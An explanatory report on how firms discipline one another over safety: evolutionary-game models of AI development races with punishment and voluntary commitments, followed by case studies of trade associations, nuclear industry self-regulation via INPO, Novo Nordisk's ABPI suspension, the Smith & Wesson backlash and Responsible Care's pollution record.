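A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, and gets it faster. Against an even mix of opponents, an unsafe developer earns 3*s* times as much as a safe one, before accounting for disasters. Safe developers therefore prevail only if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers face a dilemma in which they would all do better if everyone were safe but end up unsafe.

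The punisher in the model always develops safely. When its opponent has been unsafe, it slows the opponent in later rounds and gives up some of its own speed to do so. Han and colleagues had in mind acts such as reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate. If punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the target's by 1.0, the punisher slows from 1 to 0.7, the unsafe developer slows from 1.5 to 0.5, and the punisher wins the race.

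In the dilemma range, this kind of punishment makes unsafe play much rarer. It works best when it harms the punisher little and the target a lot, but even very inefficient punishment can help if it is severe enough. For example, if both developers stop completely, neither wins, so the unsafe one loses the prize it would otherwise have taken. In most other models of cooperation, punishment has to harm the punisher little compared with the target.

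Punishment that is effective and does little harm to the punisher also suppresses unsafe development when the risk is below 33%, even though developers as a group would do better by moving fast. Han and colleagues called this over-regulation. The punisher wins the race at any level of risk, so other players copy it even where its caution has no benefit. Nobody in the model values safety for its own sake. Punishment spreads because it slows a competitor, which makes it quite close to raising rivals' costs.

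The model also includes free-riders, developers who are always safe but never punish. Once punishers have driven out the unsafe developers, free-riders do exactly as well as punishers because there is nobody left to punish, and their numbers can drift upwards. Unsafe developers then return and exploit them. In the dilemma range, the population can keep cycling from mostly unsafe developers to mostly punishers to mostly free-riders and back.

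Rewarding safe competitors by helping them move faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, avoids over-regulation because it does not slow low-risk innovation. Han and colleagues therefore preferred rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high. But developers that give rewards remain rare in the model, because a developer does better by being safe and accepting help than by providing it.

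### Punishing only those who promised

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tried to keep the benefits of punishment without the over-regulation. Before each race, the two developers may agree to be safe. If both agree and one cheats, the other may punish it. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment, but it can't count on a slow, careful opponent, because developers willing to sign also take risks when there is no agreement.

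With *s* at 1.5 and cheap, effective punishment, the two schemes compare as follows:

| Risk of disaster | Better for developers as a group | No punishment | Punishing all unsafe play | Punishing only broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Often safe (over-regulation) | Unsafe, by developers who never signed |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Much less unsafe play | Mostly safe, with punishing signatories prevailing at the lower risks |
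| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Weak punishment allows firms to sign the agreement and then ignore it. Other signatories keep their promises but leave the punishing to others, which Han and colleagues called second-order free-riding. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) develops a related scheme in which firms pay to join a commitment run by a third party, which can reward firms that keep it or sanction those that break it.

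The model partly supports the view that breaking a pledge deserves a harsher response than never making one. But that result depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If the public or other firms would suffer, a developer should not be able to escape punishment by not making a pledge.

### Newer models and an experiment

Recent work has mostly turned from punishment by competitors to other sources of pressure. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models the reputation a developer loses when media report its misdeeds. Coverage can push self-interested developers towards safe products, but not if the information is too unreliable or if safety or media access costs too much. The need for reliability is a problem for a firm that condemns a competitor, since listeners know it may profit from being believed. *Media and responsible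 AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers' claims. They may be more credible than competitors because they have no rival product to sell.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and each firm's only way to punish the other is to race as well. Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed *g*, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest case, where the risk is constant once a firm is ahead of safety, the firms can sustain restraint if

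risk ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The threshold is 0.5 when safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1. Below 0.5, the gain from racing is too large for restraint to last. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, permanent racing by both firms is not stable.

In the middle range, a firm whose rival is racing does best to race too, so it has no reason to leave the punishment to others. This makes the threat believable, but carrying it out exposes both firms to the disaster they wanted to avoid. Ostracism would be a much better punishment if it could slow the offender without speeding up everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

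In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare a lab's private interest in slowing down with the interest all labs share. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe summed over the whole race. Under a rule binding all three labs, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A lab racing against the others would require a cut of 0.083, of which 0.075 is due to competition for the commercial prize. At the racing pace, where Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, a cut of 0.083 would lower that chance by only about two percentage points.

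Gan did not model punishment, but the same assumptions imply a strong commercial reason for it. In the calibration, a lab's odds of beating a rival improve by about 8% for each month the rival falls behind. A lab that delays a rival through a sanction therefore improves its own odds of winning, as well as getting a share of the extra safety. Setting a good example is a poor substitute, because when one lab in the model adopts the safer pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the result is much worse than under a common rule.

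An experiment suggests that slowing a competitor can backfire. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unsafe play was no less common in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict it. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

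If companies behave in the same way, a punishment that puts a reckless firm behind might make it more reckless. The evidence for this is weak. The analysis was exploratory, the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version but not in another, and players could not punish each other. Still, the earlier models exclude this possibility by assumption, because their unsafe developers never change their behavior when they fall behind.

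### What the models leave out

The race models with peer punishment leave out shared reputation, which is one of the main reasons for an industry to police itself. In those models, a disaster ruins only the reckless winner. Most of them also have only two players, so a punisher keeps the whole advantage of slowing its opponent. A firm that punished one of five competitors would share that advantage with the other four, which did nothing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the experimental game to more than two companies and has language models play it, but the players can only choose between safe and unsafe development, so they cannot punish each other.

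The punisher's power is also unrealistic. The punisher always knows when its opponent has been unsafe, never accuses anyone falsely, and can reduce the opponent's speed by a fixed amount, and the opponent can't retaliate. A critical post about a missing system card isn't guaranteed to slow a company down, and a company with enough money and computers may not slow down at all. Han and colleagues found that their results barely changed if unsafe players were sometimes caught and lost a round's income. In a race for a prize of 10,000, an occasional loss of a few units hardly matters. If frontier AI companies believe they are competing for a prize of that relative size, losing a few customers to bad publicity will not deter them much either.

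AI development may not be a race for a single prize, however. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races and neglect the social context of AI development. If several companies can prosper, current customers and reputation matter more, and criticism should be more effective.

### Predictions for real industries

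Criticism should be more common than exclusion. A firm can criticise a competitor alone, lose little by it, and get most of the credit. To exclude a competitor, a firm must control something the competitor needs, and it often needs an agreement with other firms, which is legally dangerous. In the public record, criticism will look more common relative to private pressure than it is, because outsiders rarely see private warnings.

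Established firms are likely to punish newcomers more often than one another for the same conduct. Newcomers usually have less power to retaliate and do less business with their accusers, and a standard that is expensive to meet hurts them more. A test of this prediction has to compare similar conduct, since newcomers may also be more careless. If established firms treated one another's lapses just as severely, that would count against the prediction.

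Firms can be expected to punish a competitor mainly when doing so serves both safety and profit. Cases where the two conflict can test this. Examples are a reckless company that is a valuable customer and a careful newcomer that threatens established firms' sales. If firms regularly gave up the reckless customer and left the careful newcomer alone, private gain would matter much less than the decision rule suggests.

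## How do trade associations discipline members, and when does it work?

A trade association can spread the burden of policing a careless firm across its members, so that no firm has to act alone. But the association depends on members' dues, and a firm that resents the policing can leave. Very few associations try to police their members. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash counted about seven American associations with environmental management codes, out of thousands operating nationally.

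Most of the seven represented industries that the public distrusted. The American Petroleum Institute launched its code in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The largest forestry and paper companies commissioned opinion research and learned that about 55% of people thought the industry did not manage forests sustainably. These industries sell mainly to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents, rarely notices their products, and tends not to distinguish between the companies. Each industry also has a few very large companies with enough at stake to act without much help, as in Olson's theory.

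Textile makers had a different reason. They wanted to distinguish themselves from cheap imports and to please customers such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. Their programme was optional, and about a third of the association's members took part.

Nash hypothesized that codes serve mainly to deflect regulation. If firms adopt a code only for that purpose, they have little reason to check whether anyone follows it.

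### Who joins and who complies

*Adverse selection* occurs when a scheme mainly attracts the participants its organisers least want. Lenox compared membership of a self-regulatory programme to insurance, because a firm that has an accident can tell a court that it followed its industry's recognised practices. This defence is most useful to the firms that run the greatest risks. Some careful firms may stay out because joining would associate them with riskier ones.

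*Moral hazard* occurs when protection makes people less careful. Once a firm has signed the code, it is protected and can save money by ignoring the rules.

Suppose membership is worth $3 million a year to a clean firm and $5 million to a dirty one, and compliance would cost the clean firm $1 million and the dirty one $8 million. If nobody checks, both join and neither has a financial reason to comply. If the association reliably expels violators, the clean firm complies and comes out $2 million ahead. The dirty firm would lose $3 million by complying, so it stays out.

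The association's remaining members are now clean, but the expelled firm pollutes as much as before. It would change its conduct only if membership were worth more than $8 million to it. Expulsion can therefore protect a code's reputation without making the industry safer, unless firms would lose a great deal by being outside.

### Four American programmes

In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four association programmes. They differed in how closely the association checked on its members and in what it did to those that fell short, as Nash described:

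| Programme | Checks on members | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical manufacturers) | Optional verification by a team of industry managers and outsiders | Disclosure of laggards to their peers |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | Members' own reports | Peer pressure |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Optional outside verification | Expulsion |
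| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Compulsory outside verification | Expulsion |

The sample covered more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Lenox suggested that expulsion explained the difference. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not. Responsible Care, which attracted dirtier firms, had expelled no members.

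Four programmes are a small sample, and the cause could run the other way, since an association whose members are already clean can threaten to expel violators without risking much of its income. The threat can still lose an association some members. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported that the forest and paper association, which adopted its code in 1994, had lost members over it by 1996. Lenox and Nash also compared only who joined, so their results don't show whether anyone polluted less afterwards.

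The chemical distributors' association went furthest in disciplining its members. It suspended several companies that missed a July 1992 deadline for assessing themselves, and all of them later completed the assessment and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused an outside check of their environmental policies. After it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them. By April 2000 auditors had completed more than 120 visits and told three companies to fix their systems and pay for another audit.

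The association never published the names of the companies it expelled, so it can't have relied on public shame. Nash pointed instead to the distributors' dependence on chemical manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors, and the manufacturers could stop supplying any that did badly. A common audit also spared distributors a separate inspection by each supplier. Nash suggested that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

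All 12 expulsions were for refusing a check. An association can easily prove that a member turned an auditor away, but it is much harder to judge whether a member's practices are bad enough to deserve expulsion. The audits were also fairly shallow. For instance, they established that a company had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals, but not how its workers unloaded them. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for separate inspections to find that out.

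### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later noted that INPO's job was to supplement the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rather than replace it. The utilities had a lot at stake. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counted 97 cancelled plants and billions of dollars in lost capital.

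*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official US report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked some thirty years after its founding. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the results. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest worked for other utilities and joined for that one inspection. The team examined maintenance, engineering and training, and watched operators in simulator exercises.

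INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, and only 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Others might offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former nuclear executive likened to an Academy Award.

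Poor grades also cost utilities money, because the mutual company that insured their plants, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see the grades and charged less for well-rated sites. No utility had left INPO by 2010. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have put its insurance at risk.

The insurance requirement solved the problem in the earlier example because staying outside cost a utility more than complying. It also explains why discipline could work in an industry with a terrible reputation. In Tirole's model, members of a group with a bad name have little to lose by being expelled, but a nuclear utility needed insurance whatever the public thought of the industry.

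INPO did not publish its grades, so a utility could not use a good one to look better than its neighbours, and the grading is hard to dismiss as advertising. But the secrecy also shielded bad plants from public criticism, although INPO told the NRC about serious problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questioned whether INPO could be impartial when the industry paid for its services.

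### Peach Bottom

INPO had less authority in its early years. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it. Its best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a long account of the dispute, which was then forwarded to the NRC on the company's behalf (Austin 1988).

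INPO's inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984 and rated the plant a 5 a year later. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", met him privately, and sent a team back to check on progress. By the end of 1986 the plant had improved only to a 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to management, without success.

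The regulator closed the plant, using information from contractors. INPO had pressed the company for more than two years before that, but the plant kept running, even after it received the lowest possible grade. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's own chronology doesn't support this.

INPO had more success once the plant was closed. The company blamed the operators, and an INPO panel of industry experts objected that senior management was avoiding responsibility. INPO rated the plant 5 again in September 1987. The company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, but gave in after Pate kept insisting. The interviews described worse conduct than the company had admitted, including one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

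In his letter, Pate complained that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at headquarters. He asked the chief executive to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and the case convinced other utilities that INPO could hurt them. But INPO got this result while the plant was closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. Before that, two years of private criticism had led to plans for improvement but very little progress.

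### Did the plants become safer?

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. His title refers to industry leaders' belief that a disaster at any plant would seriously damage them all, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains.

Later figures mostly support him. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer.

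It is hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, and the insurers also inspected plants. Running time is also only an indirect measure of safety. A reactor that runs 90% of the time produces 50% more electricity than one that runs 60% of the time, so the owners had a strong commercial reason to fix unreliable equipment. The best case for INPO is probably that it helped utilities learn from each other's mistakes and made it embarrassing to ignore them.

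The system could still miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. The U.S. House of Representatives later heard that less than half an inch of metal remained and that the NRC had failed to notice the corrosion for several years. INPO's teams also visited plants regularly, so they too had chances to catch it. Peer inspectors and government inspectors can miss the same problems, especially at a plant that everyone thinks is well run.

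### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

In March 2023 the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) suspended the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk for two years. Novo had sponsored a course that trained health professionals to set up weight-loss services. The course mentioned only Novo's product, and the company had not made its involvement clear, FDAnews' *Britain’s Pharma Association Suspends Novo Nordisk’s Membership* reported. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, which administers ABPI's code, investigated from June 2021 to November 2022. It decided that the course was "clearly linked" to promoting the weight-loss drug Saxenda, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*.

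Novo lost its seat on ABPI's board, its place in all ABPI groups, and its access to the association's information and briefings. It also had to send the board quarterly progress reports and undergo further audits in late 2023 and 2024. ABPI would consider readmitting it only if the audits showed clear and sustained improvement. The association had imposed such a serious sanction only seven times before in 40 years.

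Under these terms, Novo lost the benefits of membership but remained subject to the code and the PMCPA. An association that simply expels a member usually can no longer inspect it, but the ABPI watched Novo more closely than before.

Another breach came to light while Novo was under this closer scrutiny. In 2023 it told the PMCPA that an internal review of its compliance systems had found almost £8 million in undisclosed payments to the healthcare sector (*Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2024). Novo said the payments were for legitimate activities and that staff had put them in the wrong category by mistake. The PMCPA's appeal board found wider failings, including inadequate training and monitoring. Novo might have reviewed its systems without the suspension, but a company facing repeated audits has a good reason to find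 its own mistakes and report them first.

ABPI readmitted Novo in 2025 after what it called "significant and sustained improvements", according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension*. The audits covered compliance procedures and governance, according to Pharmacy Business' *Novo Nordisk’s ABPI suspension lifted after two years*. They are good evidence that Novo's controls improved, but weaker evidence about how its staff then dealt with doctors.

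The suspension did no visible damage to Novo's business. Its annual reports show worldwide sales rising from 177 billion Danish kroner in 2022 to 290 billion in 2024, and it launched its newer weight-loss drug, Wegovy, in Britain while suspended. The worldwide figures could hide a loss in Britain, but ABPI had not restricted what Novo could sell there. The suspension therefore had to put pressure on Novo in other ways, such as through embarrassment and lost influence within the industry.

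Protecting the association's code is a more plausible motive for the penalty than hurting a competitor. Rivals might have wanted to hurt Novo, which led the growing market for weight-loss drugs, but a penalty that didn't restrict its sales would have been a poor way to do it. If the association had excused a prominent member, however, the government would have had less reason to leave the policing of drug promotion partly to the industry. The case was especially awkward because ABPI's former president was a senior manager at Novo, according to Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years*.

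### The backlash against Smith & Wesson

An industry can also punish a firm for being too careful. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the largest American handgun makers, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration, hoping to escape the lawsuits that many cities had brought against gun makers over the costs of gun violence. The company agreed to supply locks with its handguns, develop guns that only an authorised user could fire, and sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct. Those dealers could not, for example, sell at gun shows unless every seller there ran background checks.

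The National Rifle Association accused Smith & Wesson of surrendering, and many gun owners stopped buying its products. Some dealers and distributors dropped the brand, partly because the code would have restricted how they did business. No other major manufacturer signed the agreement. Several joined their trade association in suing to stop governments from favouring companies that accepted its terms.

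Smith & Wesson's sales fell sharply. The company laid off workers, and its chief executive left before the end of the year. In May 2001 its British owner, Tomkins, sold it for $15 million plus the assumption of debt. Tomkins had paid $112.5 million for it in 1987. The new owners tried to win back gun owners, and the Bush administration did not enforce the agreement.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a peer sanction. Customers did much of the damage, and demand for guns had cooled after heavy buying in 1999. The attorneys general of New York and Connecticut investigated whether competitors and dealers had illegally organised a boycott, but customers and dealers could have made the same decision separately.

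The backlash was still an extremely effective deterrent, because it showed other gun makers that a separate safety deal with the government could ruin them. It relied on public criticism, lost business and refusal to cooperate, the same methods a responsible industry would use against a reckless member. Their effect on safety depended entirely on the norm they enforced, and in this industry many firms and their customers saw the safety terms themselves as the offence.

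### Conditions for effective discipline

| Target | How others learned of its conduct | What it could lose | The government's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom's operator | Peer inspections and contractors' reports | Insurance, executives' jobs | The regulator closed the plant | New management |
| Chemical distributors | Compulsory audits | Suppliers | Little direct role | Wide acceptance of audits |
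| Novo Nordisk | A complaint, then audits | Influence in the association | A regulator enforced laws on drug advertising | Better compliance procedures |
| Smith & Wesson | A public agreement | Customers and dealers | It supported the target | The safety terms lapsed |

Olson expected small groups to cooperate more easily, and the chief executives of the 26 nuclear utilities could all fit in one room. But there were few utilities before the Three Mile Island accident too, and *Changing Business as Usual* cites Rees's finding that each then behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident gave them a reason to cooperate. In the gun industry, thousands of dealers and customers were able to penalize Smith & Wesson because its offence was public and simple to understand.

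Whether firms compete for the same customers may matter more. In the 1980s most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies. They shared the blame for a neighbour's accident but could not win its customers, so they could lend it engineers without helping a rival.

**Observable conduct.** An association can punish only the violations it finds, so it needs inspectors who understand the industry. INPO had a $99 million budget in 2010, matched industry salaries and borrowed experts from its members. Copying this would be harder in an industry where inspections could reveal trade secrets. The American official in charge of offshore drilling raised this problem when the oil spill commission proposed a similar body for oil companies. The commission wanted that body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute because the institute lobbied against safety regulation, but in 2011 the industry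 set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

Membership alone is rarely worth enough to make a bad firm change. The nuclear insurer and the chemical manufacturers could withhold something a company needed to stay in business. ABPI had nothing like that to withhold, but Novo was a large company with a reputation to repair, and it had agreed to remain under the code. A firm that cared less about its reputation could have ignored the association and kept selling.

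An outside authority such as a regulator can compel a firm that has stopped listening to its peers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Customers can sometimes do the same, but only when they share the industry's norm and can tell who has broken it.

An industry's voluntary rules can fail without a regulator behind them, as they did for coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power plants. Electric utilities opposed binding rules on storing the ash and relied on a voluntary plan written by their industry group, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008, a dam holding the ash failed in eastern Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons over the surrounding land and rivers. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was also running nuclear reactors under INPO's inspections at the time.

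## Did Responsible Care make chemical firms safer, or protect their name?

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own programme for health, safety and the environment. It began in Canada in the 1980s, and by 2000 the industry had a version in 45 countries. The American version is a good test of self-regulation because researchers can compare its members with chemical firms that stayed out. The trade association that ran the American programme expelled no members for breaking the rules during roughly the programme's first decade.

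### Origins in Canada

In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but those farther away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole, so the company gained little from running its own plants well. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, traced the programme to this realisation.

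The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of principles in 1979, but it wasn't binding. A dozen members signed it in 1983. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident, a judge would use the statement to decide whether a company had taken proper care. In 1984, the Bhopal disaster and a poll that found wide public distrust of the industry persuaded the association to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership. It later added six codes with 152 requirements, after consulting a panel of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates.

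The association also hoped to head off regulation. Canada was reviewing its law on toxic substances, and the association's president warned in a speech that public mistrust could lead to "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions".

Enforcement relied mostly on embarrassment. Chief executives met every three months in regional groups, where they reported their progress and offered each other help. Large companies showed smaller ones how to cut emissions, despite some unease about helping competitors. From 1994, a team of industry experts, an advisory panel member and a local resident also checked each company.

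As of 1998, the association had asked one company to leave, and the stated reason was its failure to carry out the required public outreach, not pollution. In 1995 Tioxide, a member, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental law, but companies that broke the law did not automatically lose their certification. Officials admitted that this was a dilemma. Keeping an offender could discredit the programme, but expelling it would end the association's influence over a company whose accidents would still hurt everyone else.

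### The American programme

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. The association required its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

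The codes set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own goals and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive.

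The association's rules allowed it to revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the programme. It had never done so when King and Lenox studied it, although it had begun to contact slow members and offer them help. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust limits on joint penalties were part of the reason. Unlike the nuclear industry's institute, the association also did not require outside inspections, which might have uncovered violations.

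### King and Lenox's comparison

Since 1987, American law has required large factories to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996.

They weighted each chemical by toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers emergency rules. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

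Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms. Such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, so it makes sense that they joined. But they also polluted more than similar firms and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. This looks like adverse selection, although some dirty firms may have joined to learn how to clean up. The mix of members showed little sign of changing after 1990.

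From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. In the main model for firms, the gap was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. The gap was smaller for individual plants, but statistically significant at both levels.

The main models compare members with non-members after adjusting for size, earlier pollution, branch of industry and name recognition. They use data on every member but can't adjust for unmeasured differences. For example, if members looked dirtier in 1990 only because they counted their releases more carefully, they would have had less waste left to eliminate than their scores implied, and slower progress would not mean less effort.

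King and Lenox also used *fixed-effects* models, which give each firm or plant its own baseline and so remove any unmeasured difference that stays constant over time. These models test whether a firm improved faster in its years as a member than in its years outside the program. But 130 firms were already members in 1990, the first year of this comparison, and the total had grown to only 160 by 1996. A firm that belonged throughout has no non-member years to compare, so the estimate depends on the few firms that joined or left during that period.

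In these models the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but this does not show that there was no gap. For firms, the estimate grew from 0.045 to 0.070 while its margin of error almost tripled, so members may have improved much more slowly than other firms or at about the same rate. For plants, the estimate was close to zero. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, but were more confident that it had not speeded it up.

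Another of their comparisons is more informative about the founding members because it includes the three years before the programme began. It uses the yearly percentage cut in total toxicity-weighted emissions, and the table shows how much that rate rose from 1990 onwards.

| Model | Rise for non-members (percentage points) | Rise for members (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
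| Firms, fixed effects | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, fixed effects | 19.3 | 10.7 |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant in every row, including those with fixed effects. In the firm-level figures, members appear to have barely sped up. In the plant-level figures, members' plants did speed up, but only about half as much as the others. But three years is a short baseline, and these models explain very little of the variation in emissions, which often change abruptly when a plant installs new equipment.

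The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association could truthfully advertise large cuts by its members even if its programme had achieved nothing. Canada's association reported that its members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues noted that companies also faced government reporting rules, legal limits on some chemicals and a separate voluntary programme sponsored by the government. Their interviewees still thought Responsible Care had helped by getting every member to make cuts, not just a few leaders. This is hard to test in Canada because the association's members made more than 90% of the country's chemicals, leaving few other firms for comparison.

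### Higher pollution at members' plants

A firm's reasons for joining a programme may also affect how much it pollutes. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to separate the effect of membership from those reasons by using *instrumental variables*, which are influences on membership that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For instance, if local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins as a result, its Louisiana plant belongs to a member firm for a reason unrelated to Louisiana.

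A study of 3,278 American plants between 1988 and 2001 found that toxicity-weighted pollution was, on average, 15.9% higher at plants owned by Responsible Care members than at comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equaled roughly four years of progress.

The method fails if a firm's plants learn from each other. If Dow's engineers in New Jersey find a cheaper way to cut waste and the company adopts it in Louisiana, pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana. Statistical tests can detect some problems of this kind but can't rule them out. The size of the effect also varied between versions of the research. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of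 that analysis, air pollution was 7% to 9% higher at members' plants. Neither the draft nor the published study found that membership reduced pollution on average, and that conclusion is more reliable than the exact figure of 15.9%.

A plausible explanation is moral hazard, since a member kept the programme's protection whether or not it cut its emissions.

### Why non-members improved faster

King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have had a greater effect on firms outside it, perhaps by drawing the attention of activists, regulators and other outsiders to them. Once most large firms had joined, a firm that hadn't may have looked suspicious.

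The programme could also have helped non-members more directly. Its codes directed members to check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, many of which were chemical firms, and to train them where necessary. Tighter federal rules could explain why the whole industry improved, but they don't easily explain why members lagged behind non-members, unless the rules affected the two groups differently.

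If the programme did push non-members to improve, the 15.9% gap is harder to interpret. Suppose that without Responsible Care, two similar plants would each have emitted 100 units. The programme has no effect on the member's plant, but it puts outside pressure on the non-member, which cuts its emissions to 86. The member now pollutes about 16% more than the non-member, even though the programme has lowered total pollution and raised no one's. A comparison between members and non-members can't distinguish this case from one in which members became careless.

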